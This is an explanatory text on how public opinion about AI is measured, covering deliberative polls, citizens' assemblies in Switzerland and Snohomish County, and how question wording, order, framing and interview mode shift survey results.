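A poor forecast doesn't make a hope or a fear mistaken. Denise, the invented nurse, expected AI in 2046 to do mostly paperwork. If machines can run her whole ward by then, she will be wrong about the technology but have just as much reason to want a working life for her daughter. Policy preferences depend much more on forecasts than hopes and fears do. A voter who opposes licensing AI companies because he thinks powerful systems are fifty years away might support it if he thought they were five. Pollsters could test this by asking the same policy question under a slow and a fast timetable.

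## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies on AI

Unlike the respondents to these polls, members of a mini-public have hours or days to study AI before they give their final answers. Since October 2025, mini-publics in the United States, India and Switzerland have discussed AI agents, smart glasses, a state law on automated decisions and one county government's software. Members of several of these panels accepted some uses of AI but wanted people to stay in charge of important decisions. They mostly discussed present uses of AI rather than a society transformed by AI.

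### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, who now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, began developing the deliberative poll in the late 1980s to improve on ordinary polling. He held the first one in the United Kingdom in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). In a deliberative poll, the organisers first give everyone in their sample a questionnaire, as in any other survey. They might ask whether companies should need a licence to release a powerful AI model.

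Participants then read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. A slanted briefing could determine the result, so organisers usually ask outsiders to check it. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, and each group chooses questions for a panel of experts who hold different views. At the end, everyone fills in the same questionnaire again in private. They don't have to agree or produce a joint statement.

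A control group answers both questionnaires without joining the discussions. This invented example shows why it matters:

| | Support for licensing, first questionnaire | Second questionnaire | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Control group | 41% | 46% | +5 points |

Support rose by 15 points among participants, but it also rose by 5 points in the control group, who stayed at home, perhaps because AI was in the news or because the first questionnaire had started them thinking. The best estimate of the event's effect is therefore 10 points. Without a control group, the organisers would credit the event with all 15. Analysts compare the changes, not just the final percentages, because people who volunteer to discuss AI may have differed from the control group from the start.

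An average can also hide many individual changes of opinion. If a fifth of the participants switched from support to opposition and another fifth switched from opposition to support, the percentages would stay the same, even though two in five people had changed their minds.

Stanford has used this design on questions about AI since at least 2023, when it ran a forum for Meta on how chatbots should interact with people. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States with 1,108 people who did not deliberate.

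### What a citizens' assembly does differently

Participants in a deliberative poll judge proposals that the organisers wrote. If the organisers at Stanford didn't think of a tax on companies whose AI puts people out of work, no participant can vote for one. Members of a citizens' assembly write their own proposals, so they can include ideas that no pollster listed.

Members of a citizens' assembly also have to agree on the wording of their final list and approve it by a vote. This gives a persuasive or stubborn member more influence than they would have over a private questionnaire, and a fear shared by a third of the members may not appear in the list. Because assemblies often have no control group, it is hard to tell whether members changed their minds through discussion or just wrote down what they already thought.

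### Two Stanford polls, on a Colorado law and on AI agents

In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on the Colorado Consumer AI Act. The law covers algorithms that predict things about people and help make decisions about them, but not generative AI such as chatbots. An employer might use such an algorithm to score job applicants, or a landlord to predict which tenants will pay on time. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, participants discussed consumer rights, the legal responsibilities of companies that build or use these systems, and AI in workplaces, health care and housing.

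The national sample had 202 participants and a control group of 273. A separate Colorado sample had 52 participants and a control group of 67. These groups are small enough that, even if all four were simple random samples, chance could easily produce a gap of 9 percentage points between the two national groups and 18 points between the two Colorado groups. The lab can detect somewhat smaller effects by following each person's answers from one questionnaire to the next, but only a large effect would be clear among the Coloradans, the people living under the law. The law that participants were judging was also subject to change, since the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* set out in 2026 to repeal and re-enact its provisions.

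A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which might book a trip or pay a bill for a user. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part as partners. Participants met on Stanford's online platform, which uses AI to help run the discussions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists several outside bodies that checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Some of these reviewers also answered participants' questions.

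In Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to get their approval before acting. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They preferred agents that ask about a user's customs to agents that guess from location or language. An agent ordering food for a wedding in Jaipur, for example, would ask what the guests eat.

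Neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's summary gives percentages, so "more open" could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 45% to 70%. Participants may also not have changed their minds. Someone who doesn't want software to spend her money freely can accept software that asks her permission first, and she would probably have said so before the forum if asked about both.

There is some evidence that people already held much the same view before any deliberation. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed more than a thousand people around the world who had not deliberated, and passed the results to the forum. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes situations, even if asking makes them slower.

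The six partner companies had an obvious interest in the subject. According to Meta, the forum's guiding questions were how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that companies will build agents. Participants could still object to this during the discussion, but the forum was mainly about the conditions under which people would accept the product. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has said that more companies would join a 2026 forum with a wider scope.

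### Forty citizens in French-speaking Switzerland

The Swiss assembly is especially useful because its organisers surveyed the region first. For the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random, and 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing to spend four days in an assembly, and the organisers chose 40 of them by weighted draw. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, worked with the University of Geneva and Demoscan, an association that designs such assemblies.

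The members met over two weekends in November 2025. On the first day, the EPFL professor Marcel Salathé explained how AI works and what it takes to build, and two members of the national parliament talked about regulation, data security and Switzerland's digital independence. On the second day, members heard more from experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups of issues. On the third day they cut these to five, and a separate small group set objectives for each. On the last day, members drafted proposals and debated them together, voting where they had to choose. They corrected the text on a large screen so that everyone could see the changes, and used no AI at any stage.

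EPFL counts 20 proposals, although its final text lists 19. Some follow the survey closely, while others do not.

| What the 734 survey respondents said | What the 40 members proposed |
|---|---|
| 81% were very or extremely concerned about hacking and other malicious uses | A federal task force against cybercrime |
| 68% made privacy and personal data a political priority | A law on good practice, a body to audit it, and courses on data protection |
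| 90% wanted AI systems to tell users that they are dealing with a machine | A label to certify that a person created a work |
| 59% were very or extremely concerned about job losses, and about 17% made workers a priority | A tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and money for retraining |
| About 10% made fair access to AI a priority | Training and public education, to help open up access to everyone |
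| 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and about 40% made preventing this a priority | No specific proposal |

The figures of 17%, 10% and 40% are rough estimates of shares of respondents. Respondents could choose two priorities, and EPFL gives most results as shares of all answers. Data protection received 36.4% of answers and was chosen by 68% of respondents, so the other shares were multiplied by the same ratio.

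Work and access were two of the assembly's five issues, though few survey respondents had made them a priority. Discussion may have convinced members that these subjects mattered more than they had thought. But survey respondents could choose only two priorities, so the results could differ even if nobody had changed their mind. Someone who picks data protection and cybercrime when limited to two might add jobs if allowed five.

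A lack of room can't explain why uncontrollable AI has no proposal of its own, since more than twice as many respondents had made it a priority as had chosen workers. The preamble comes closest, with a call to limit how far AI systems can make decisions autonomously and the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". Members may have thought that Switzerland could do little about the problem alone. They may also have concentrated on subjects the speakers had covered, and EPFL's outline of the first day's talks doesn't mention loss of control.

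The organisers' influence is easier to suspect in the members' call for lasting public funding for AI research, which named EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model, among the possible recipients. EPFL had paid for part of the assembly, hosted it and supplied the main speaker. But members may well have reached the same view anyway, because 57% of survey respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies.

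In an exit survey, the members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. That is good evidence that they felt fairly treated, but people can't easily notice what a speaker has left out. They also reported a statistically significant shift towards a more favourable view of AI. Without a control group, it isn't clear how much of the shift came from the talks, the other members, or enjoying four days as guests of an AI centre.

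### Snohomish County, Washington

The assembly in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, addressed the narrower question of how the county government should use AI. Reporters had discovered that city officials in the area were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy, and some county councillors wanted to know what the public expected. Civic Genius, a nonprofit that runs such events, mailed 15,000 invitations to randomly chosen addresses, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Members received $500 each and free childcare.

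Sources disagree about how many people took part. The National Civic League, which supported the project, says 40 residents began work in May 2026, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the same number. But KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) and Sanford's *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (2026) put the membership at 29. The final vote fits 29 better, because one recommendation received 79%, which matches 23 votes out of 29 but no whole number of votes out of 40.

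The members met for six days over three weekends. They heard from law and technology professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. They also saw a list of the AI tools the county already had, including cameras that read number plates and a program that suggests questions to 911 operators. This annoyed some members, and one asked why they were there if the county was already using it all.

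Members wrote ideas on sheets around the room, and others added comments on sticky notes. One group wanted the county to drop any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time. Others thought that was far too lenient and preferred 5%. Assembly members can argue over a number like this, which survey respondents usually can't do. A pollster could ask whether the county should stop using inaccurate systems and get near-universal agreement, without learning that people disagree about what "inaccurate" means.

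On the last day, members voted anonymously on their phones and approved 35 of more than 50 recommendations, each of which needed 80% to pass. Under these recommendations, the county would make sure that people always make the final decision, tell residents when they are communicating with AI, and disclose when staff have used it to answer an email. Residents would have legal recourse if their data leaked. A new oversight board of experts, residents and county staff would classify each system by risk and decide how to audit it. The county council received the report in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*).

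The recommendation that got 79% was that the county should use AI to help employees, not to replace whole departments or types of job. If all 29 members voted, it failed by one vote. The final report still listed it as having "broad support", along with other recommendations that more than half of the members backed. But anyone who reads only the 35 recommendations that passed could conclude that the assembly didn't much mind if AI replaced county workers.

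Jessica Rhodes, who works with children at an elementary school, explained the case against it, saying that the county couldn't justify keeping every employee while also paying for a system that did their work. Rhodes had joined because she was "very against AI", so members didn't simply vote with their side. Her main complaint was that when people raised the environmental harm from data centres, facilitators told them to get back to the subject. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add these as an appendix. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, replied that the assembly had to concentrate on its assigned question.

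### Why opinions move

Some members of the Snohomish assembly described how their views had changed. Hillary Moralez, who jokes that she is a Luddite, learned that AI could help with services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, joined the assembly to help the county get the most out of AI and began to think more about fairness. Their views seem to have moved closer together, though perhaps for quite different reasons.

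Information is the simplest explanation. Arnesen and colleagues held a deliberative poll on the use of AI in government decisions, which is listed among the technology work of Stanford CDDRL, the centre that houses Fishkin's lab. Support for AI in such decisions rose after people learned about particular uses, and the researchers used a control group to rule out outside events. The result fits the Swiss exit survey, but it doesn't follow that people always become keener on AI as they learn more, because somebody had selected the uses they learned about. Support might well have fallen if they had learned about cases where an algorithm wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud.

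People may also respond to good arguments, even when they learn no new facts. Researchers used a language model to help code 6,232 statements from an event with 617 participants in 116 small groups, then compared the statements with the participants' questionnaires. Groups whose members spoke in favour of a proposal tended to move towards it afterwards. The link was stronger when speakers gave good reasons, but whether an argument was new to the discussion made no difference.

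Well-reasoned statements had a stronger link with opinion change than poorly reasoned ones, which is some evidence against pure group pressure. If people had simply gone along with the majority, the quality of the reasoning should not have mattered. But the researchers didn't decide which groups heard good arguments. A group of confident, well-educated people might both give better reasons and be quicker to revise its opinions. Statements of support may also have been early signs of a shift in opinion rather than its cause.

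Organisers try to limit group pressure by letting people answer alone. Stanford's participants fill in private questionnaires, and the Snohomish members voted anonymously. Neither arrangement helps someone who kept an unpopular opinion to herself during the discussion and gradually came to doubt it. The Swiss members worked on their final text together in one room, where it must have been harder to keep objecting to a sentence that everyone else liked.

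Organisers can also influence people through their choice of material, even when they mean to be fair. In Snohomish, facilitators had members act out scenes, including one in which a person having a heart attack called 911 and reached an AI that failed to recognise how serious it was. Moralez later remarked that almost everyone hated AI calls. They may have hated them already, since most people have dealt with an annoying automated phone line. But the published accounts don't mention a scene in which a caller who spoke no English got help at once because an AI could translate. The county executive also kept county employees from speaking to the assembly, to protect its independence, so members wrote rules for staff without hearing from them.

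The question put to an assembly can limit how far opinions go. Moralez said she had hoped to "basically just stop everything" but now understood that this was "completely not an option". She may have come to want something different, or she may still have wanted a county without AI but concluded that the assembly wouldn't recommend one. In either case, a researcher who saw only her vote would count her as more accepting of AI.

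Average opinion can appear to change when nobody has changed their mind. If people who dislike AI are more likely to drop out, those who remain will look more enthusiastic than the group that started. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports on a national deliberative poll with 570 people in its treatment and control groups, of whom 271 completed the questionnaire after deliberation. Analysts can check whether dropout affected the average by comparing the first answers of people who stayed and people who left.

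Organisers could distinguish between these explanations by giving some participants only the briefing while others also discuss it, or by having different groups hear different experts. Political scientists have already tested parts of the deliberative poll separately on other subjects. For AI, the choice of experts seems most important to vary, because experts disagree so much about where the technology is going.

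### Whether talking to an AI has the same effect

*DeliberationBench* offers indirect evidence about what changes people's views. It proposes that an AI model's influence on its users is acceptable when it resembles the influence of a deliberative poll on the same topic. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* explains the idea. More than 4,000 Americans took part, some discussing policy proposals with one of six leading AI models while a control group talked about travel. The researchers measured participants' views before and after, then compared the changes with those in earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals.

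Across the 65 proposals as a whole, the AI conversations moved people in the same direction as deliberation had, though they could still push people the opposite way on some proposals. If deliberation had raised support for one proposal by ten points and lowered it for another by five, a conversation with an AI would tend to make the first more popular relative to the second. The changes were about the same size for all six models, and modest compared with those in earlier studies where researchers told a model to persuade people.

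People who talked to the AI did so alone, so other participants couldn't pressure them. Their opinions still tended to move in the same direction, which suggests that information and argument account for some of the opinion change in a deliberative poll, but doesn't show how much.

The match may also arise because the published text that AI models learn from included the briefings and results of these polls. Even if it didn't, the models and the briefings may both reflect the outlook of educated people who write about policy. The benchmark can't detect a bias they share because it treats the effect of deliberation as the standard, so an AI that repeated the slant of a one-sided briefing would score well.

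Even if a chatbot matched experts on most subjects, it might not be a fair guide to questions about AI. An AI company has a stake in how its chatbot answers questions such as whether the government should license AI companies. Replacing experts with a chatbot would make large deliberations much cheaper, but organisers should first check whether its answers about AI are fair.

### Present-day AI and the question of a transformed society

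The Snohomish assembly dealt with one county's services, and the Colorado poll with a law on algorithms that companies already use. The AI agents forum looked slightly further ahead, since few people yet let software handle their money. Another forum that Meta and Stanford held in November 2025 asked about a later date. In it, 300 people from the United States and 250 from India discussed AI wearables such as smart glasses, and participants strongly supported giving users control over what the devices collect (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*). The US report (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026) has a section on wearables ten years from now, but people can imagine wearing better glasses in 2035 without imagining that machines do most people's jobs.

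The assembly on the pace of AI that Landemore and Tang have proposed would address transformative AI much more directly, but its members would be harder to brief. Experts can disagree about whether the Colorado law is wise, but they can all read what it requires. Experts on transformative AI disagree about whether it is coming, how soon, and what it would do. Members may spend the whole weekend trying to work out which experts are right, and have little time left to consider what they would want if such AI arrived.

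Organisers could avoid this by asking participants to assume a particular future, as Pauketat and colleagues did in their survey on sentient AI. Organisers could also give each half of an assembly a different timeline for AI development, to find out which recommendations depend on the forecast.

They would also need to record the objectives behind recommendations. The Swiss members asked policymakers to spend more on sports clubs, scouts, theatre and dance so that people would keep meeting one another and Switzerland would not fall into an "all-AI" world. Without that stated objective, the recommendation would look like an ordinary request for arts and leisure funding.

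## How wording, order and the interviewer change the answers

Worry about an AI catastrophe looks rare in Anthropic's interviews but widespread in a Quinnipiac University poll. In December 2025, 6.7% of Anthropic's interviewees raised existential risk from AI. The 330 Americans who wrote down their fears for Moreira and colleagues mentioned AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival.

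Other figures fall in between. In a late 2024 YouGov survey reported by MarketingProfs, 36% were concerned about AI ending the human race. Of Jain's voters, 27% thought extinction likely.

| Source | What people did | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Answered an open question about AI development that would go against their vision or values | December 2025 | 6.7% raised existential risk |
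| Moreira and colleagues | Wrote down their fears about AI | Published in 2025 | 49 mentions of uncontrollable AI, so at most 15% of people |
| Jain | Said how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct | May–June 2026 | 27% said likely |
| YouGov, reported by MarketingProfs | Said how concerned they were about AI ending the human race | November–December 2024 | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Said how concerned they were that AI could potentially threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

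### What could explain a gap of 66 points

Anthropic and Moreira's team asked open questions, while Quinnipiac named the danger and asked how concerned people were. An open question mainly measures *salience*, or what comes to mind without a reminder, while a closed question measures agreement with an idea the pollster supplies. The three studies also reached different people at different times.

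Timing probably explains only part of the gap. Quinnipiac polled people after warnings about rogue AI agents, in a month when YouGov described concerns about AI as rising quickly. Views on extinction have also changed before. In spring 2023, YouGov found 46% of US adult citizens concerned about AI ending the human race, ten points more than in late 2024. But the Pew Research Center (2026) finds that general worry about AI has hardly changed in the past year. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March.

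Differences between the samples don't explain most of it either. Anthropic interviewed Claude users worldwide, and those in Africa, Latin America and South and Southeast Asia tended to talk less about abstract dangers such as existential risk. An all-American sample would probably have mentioned these dangers somewhat more often. But people who know AI well aren't necessarily less afraid of extinction. In the late-2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. Moreira and colleagues also recruited only US residents, yet no more than 15% of participants raised uncontrollable AI.

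Some of the fear may have ended up in Anthropic's other categories. Loss of autonomy, at 21.9%, included AI making decisions without oversight, and malicious use, at 13.0%, included bioweapons. A person in either group might well have told Quinnipiac that AI could threaten human survival. An answer about something else could also be mistaken for fear of rogue AI. The app builder who published a transcript as *anthropic research subject #80,508* asked, "If AI is going to do what it wants, then why am I here?" while talking about tools that rewrite a user's prompts.

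The best evidence on salience comes from surveys that asked the same people two kinds of question. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Only about 2% did both, since 25% thought extinction likely and did not name AI. So about one in fourteen of the voters who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue, compared with about one in eighteen of the others, a difference that rounding could explain. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on whether a voter treated it as a political priority.

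The same voters answered both questions in the same week, so neither the sample nor the date can explain this 66-point gap. But one question was about likelihood and the other about political importance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an open question. None of these studies randomly assigned people to an open or a closed question about AI's dangers. Without such an experiment, we can say that far more people agree with the fear than mention it unprompted, but not how much of the gap comes from the question format.

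### Lists and reminders

Researchers have run that experiment on other subjects. For *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked some Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. They gave others a list of four problems that people rarely name, and told them they could name a different one if they preferred. The four were the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. About 2% of people who answered the open question named any of the four, but 60% of those given the list chose one of them.

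A list of answers reminds people of things they had forgotten and shows them what sort of answer the researcher wants. In another experiment, Schuman and Scott asked people about important events or changes of the previous fifty years. About 1% mentioned the invention of the computer when they had to think of their own answer, and about 30% chose it from a list. Many of those who had to think of their own answer had probably assumed that an "event" meant a war or an assassination. Likewise, somebody who has just told Anthropic's interviewer that they want help with their side projects may not think human extinction is a suitable answer when asked what would go against that vision.

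Lists can also leave out a concern that has become common since they were written. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Schuman and Stanley Presser describe a survey from the cold winter of 1977, when fuel was short. About a fifth of the people who answered an open question named energy as the country's main problem. Hardly anyone did so when offered a list that left it out. A list of AI harms from early 2025 could easily omit something people were worrying about by the end of 2026.

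Length limits can also change the answers. Moreira and colleagues limited written answers to 350 characters, or about sixty words. A participant with five fears had to leave some out, and may have mentioned losing her job but not uncontrollable AI.

### Easy agreement and missing opinions

Some people agree with almost any statement that sounds reasonable, because agreeing is polite and takes less thought than looking for objections. In a study by Schuman and Presser, about 60% of one group of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. About 57% of another group agreed with the opposite statement, that social conditions are more to blame. Some people must have been willing to agree with either statement.

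A pollster who asks whether people agree that "AI is a threat to humanity" will find more agreement than one who asks them to choose between that statement and its opposite. But a forced choice leaves no room for anyone who thinks both statements are partly true. Roser notes that many people take a middle answer when a pollster offers one.

People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse examined a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he reported that only about 13 in 20 took the same side of an issue from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse concluded that many had no real opinion and had answered more or less at random.

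In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act, a law that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. The Pew Research Center's "not sure" option also lets people say they have no opinion.

The people who judged the imaginary law may have guessed what it did from its name and relied on how they felt about the government, rather than answering at random. A question about superintelligence may similarly measure how people feel about AI companies rather than what they think about superintelligence. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in those companies' leaders.

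People can also have real opinions about vague ideas. Jain's poll found that voters would support a universal basic income if AI caused some of the widespread problems they fear. Jerusalem Demsas, who edits The Argument, pointed out that this might mean giving everyone $15,000 or $50,000. Voters who haven't thought about the amount haven't really decided whether to support the policy.

Moreira and colleagues included an absurd option to catch people who weren't paying attention. Participants could wish for money to "prevent AI from turning all humans into pineapples overnight" or for a genuine priority. The researchers excluded anyone who chose the pineapple option. Such checks don't catch people who pay attention but have no opinion.

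### Question order and framing

An earlier question can change what a later one means. In 1948, the pollsters Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether Communist reporters should be free to work in the United States. When this question came first, 36% said yes. When it came after a question about whether American reporters should be free to work in the Soviet Union, 73% said yes, apparently because refusing then looked unfair. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and got 55% and 75%.

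Order doesn't always have much effect. Some suspected that YouGov's first poll on AI and extinction, in 2023, had raised concern because YouGov had just asked about a pause in AI development and mentioned fears of profound risks. In a second poll, YouGov dropped the question about the pause and let people answer that AI could not end humanity. Although 10% chose this answer, 18% were still very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, almost the same as before. Both changes should have lowered concern, so they are unlikely to have cancelled each other out. But the two polls covered slightly different populations, so the result is weaker evidence than a random split within one poll would have been.

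A *framing effect* occurs when rewording a question changes people's answers even though its substance stays the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% preferred the certain option. A second group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. These options were the same as the first group's, but 78% preferred the gamble. People tend to play safe when they think about gains and take risks to avoid losses.

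People's answers can depend on whether a pollster describes an AI policy as protecting two-thirds of jobs or giving up a third of them. The verb can matter too. In 1940, Donald Rugg compared two questions about public speeches against democracy. Among people with an opinion, 54% said the United States should *forbid* them, but 75% said it should not *allow* them. Forbidding something sounds harsher than not allowing it. A poll about superintelligence would probably find more support for a ban if it asked whether governments should allow companies to build it than if it asked whether governments should forbid it.

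What people have recently read can also affect their answers. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI catastrophes, present-day harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained higher than concern about catastrophe. This is evidence against the criticism that talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. It also suggests that the news about rogue agents may have raised Quinnipiac's 73% a little, though the experiments varied what people read, not how a question was worded.

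### Wanting to make a good impression

People give answers that make them look good, especially when speaking to an interviewer. In 2014, the Pew Research Center randomly assigned about 3,000 members of its panel to answer the same questions by phone or online. On the phone, 62% said they were very satisfied with their family life, compared with 44% online.

Quinnipiac interviewed people by phone, while YouGov surveyed them online. We don't know which way this would shift answers about human survival. Some people might be embarrassed to tell a stranger they're afraid of AI, and others might not want to sound complacent about everyone dying.

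People may also soften their answers when the interviewer is an AI. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney had people complete a session with a computer and then rate its performance. People gave higher ratings when they answered on that same computer than when they used another computer or pencil and paper. Those computers only displayed text, whereas Claude thanks people and compliments their answers, so people may find it even harder to criticize AI when talking to Claude. To test this, researchers could have Claude interview half of a sample about AI while the other half answered the same questions on a plain form.

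### Questions about you and about your society

Americans are much more pessimistic about the job market than about their own jobs. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. But according to TechSpot, only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21%. People in the late-2024 YouGov survey were also more likely to expect AI to harm society and the economy than to harm them personally.

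Part of the gap may be *unrealistic optimism*, which the psychologist Neil Weinstein described in 1980. He asked students to compare their chances with their classmates', and on average they thought good things were more likely to happen to them and bad things less likely, which couldn't be true of all of them. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, explains the poll in a similar way, saying people are readier to predict a tougher labour market than to picture themselves losing out in it.

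But the two answers can be consistent. If AI eliminated one job in twenty, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be right, and so would most of the workers who expected to keep theirs. The questions also differed, with one asking all adults what they expected and the other asking workers how concerned they were.

Whether a question asks about "you" or "your society" affects the kind of hopes people describe as well as how optimistic they are. Anthropic's interviewer asked people what they would choose if a magic wand let AI help them with anything in their lives, and the answers suited a question about one's own life. By Anthropic's estimate, about a third were about gaining time, money or mental space, another quarter were about better work, and about a fifth were about learning, healing or personal growth. The app builder wanted help with the small tasks that piled up around several side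 projects.

Textor asked people to describe a good future for their whole society. Vicsek and Pinter asked a similar question about good and bad futures for the world, and their students talked about health care, education and safety in every country. Even a student who borrowed an image of people sitting at home all day from the film *WALL-E* worried about what would become of people in general once robots did everything.

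An analyst can't work out what people want for society by adding up what they want for themselves. Somebody looking for work might like AI to write a hundred job applications in an evening, but also want employers to read every application carefully, which they can't do if everyone sends a hundred. A company that asks only what people want for themselves will hear that it should build the application writer, while a government may learn that people want fair hiring but not how much they dislike filling in forms if it asks only about society.

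Moreira and colleagues found that participants who knew less about AI tended to describe personal or immediate effects, while those who knew more talked about broader ones. A question about society may therefore produce better answers from well-informed people and vaguer ones from everyone else. Researchers who want to hear both personal and societal hopes can ask both questions, but they should vary the order, because someone who has just talked about their own inbox may still be thinking about it when asked about society.

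### Futures that nobody has seen

People asked about a distant future can't rely on memory, so a good story can influence them more than it should. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average estimate was about 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete break, and their average was about 0.47%. An invasion and a break together can't be more likely than a break alone, but the invasion explained why relations might break down, which made the break easier to picture.

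AI researchers have given a similar pattern of answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and randomly varied the wording. The median answer was 5%, but it was 10% when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI, which is only one of the ways it could happen. Members of the public know far less about AI, so they are probably at least as easily swayed by a plausible story.

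Wording had an even bigger effect on forecasts in the same survey. The researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines doing every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the date was 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be about the same. A pollster who asks the public about automating "tasks" may also get a very different answer from one who asks about "jobs".

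The time horizon in a question also affects the answers. Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope have found that people think about distant events in terms of general aims and near ones in terms of practical details. A voter may want AI to be safe and fair when asked about 2100, but want to know who pays for it when asked about next year. The Budapest students' films and vague good futures may partly reflect the 50-to-100-year horizon, and not only the imagination gap.

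Telling people that advanced AI will arrive sooner doesn't necessarily change what they want governments to do. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly gave 2,440 US adults a forecast that advanced AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or no forecast. The shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but hardly affected when they expected job losses or whether they supported retraining and a universal basic income. Perhaps people had already made up their minds about these policies, or perhaps they didn't believe the forecast they had just read. If they didn't believe it, the experiment is weak evidence of how they would react to advanced AI that really was about to arrive.

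Researchers can avoid vague answers by supplying a detailed scenario, but respondents then have to answer within its assumptions. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a story about AI companies automating their own research. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone, and in the other, a small group of people controls a superintelligent system. Respondents who had to choose between them would surely choose the second, but they couldn't say that they would rather nobody built superintelligence, because somebody builds it in both. Journalists might then report that most people favour superintelligence under human control.

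### Remedies and their costs

A *split sample*, in which a random half of respondents gets a different version of a question, is the most reliable way to measure the effect of wording. It produces two figures instead of one, and each is less precise because it comes from half the sample. If a pollster divides 2,000 people into two groups of 1,000, a difference between them of up to about 4.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance, even with simple random samples. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 8,000 people in total.

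Randomising the order of questions or options takes almost no effort in an online survey. Moreira and colleagues, for example, randomised both the order of the pairs they showed people and which statement appeared on the left. This spreads the effect of order evenly across the sample, but each person may still react to the order they get. If a study split 60 interviews between two orders, only 30 people would get each one, too few to measure anything but a large effect. An interviewer who starts with questions about catastrophe may also upset people before they have said what they hope for.

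Neutral probes keep the interviewer's ideas out of the answers. They also slow the interview, and some respondents will repeat themselves or give up. An interviewer who never suggests anything won't learn what respondents think about possibilities that haven't occurred to them, so it's best to save suggestions for the end, as in Denise's interview.

Paired good and bad scenarios help most when they involve the same amount of change. A researcher could describe two societies in which machines do nearly all the work, one where everyone shares the proceeds and one where a few owners keep them. Respondents could compare the two without having to invent a good future. But two scenarios take twice as long to read, and people may assume that they are equally likely or that no others are possible. It is safer to ask respondents to describe the futures they imagine before showing them the scenarios.

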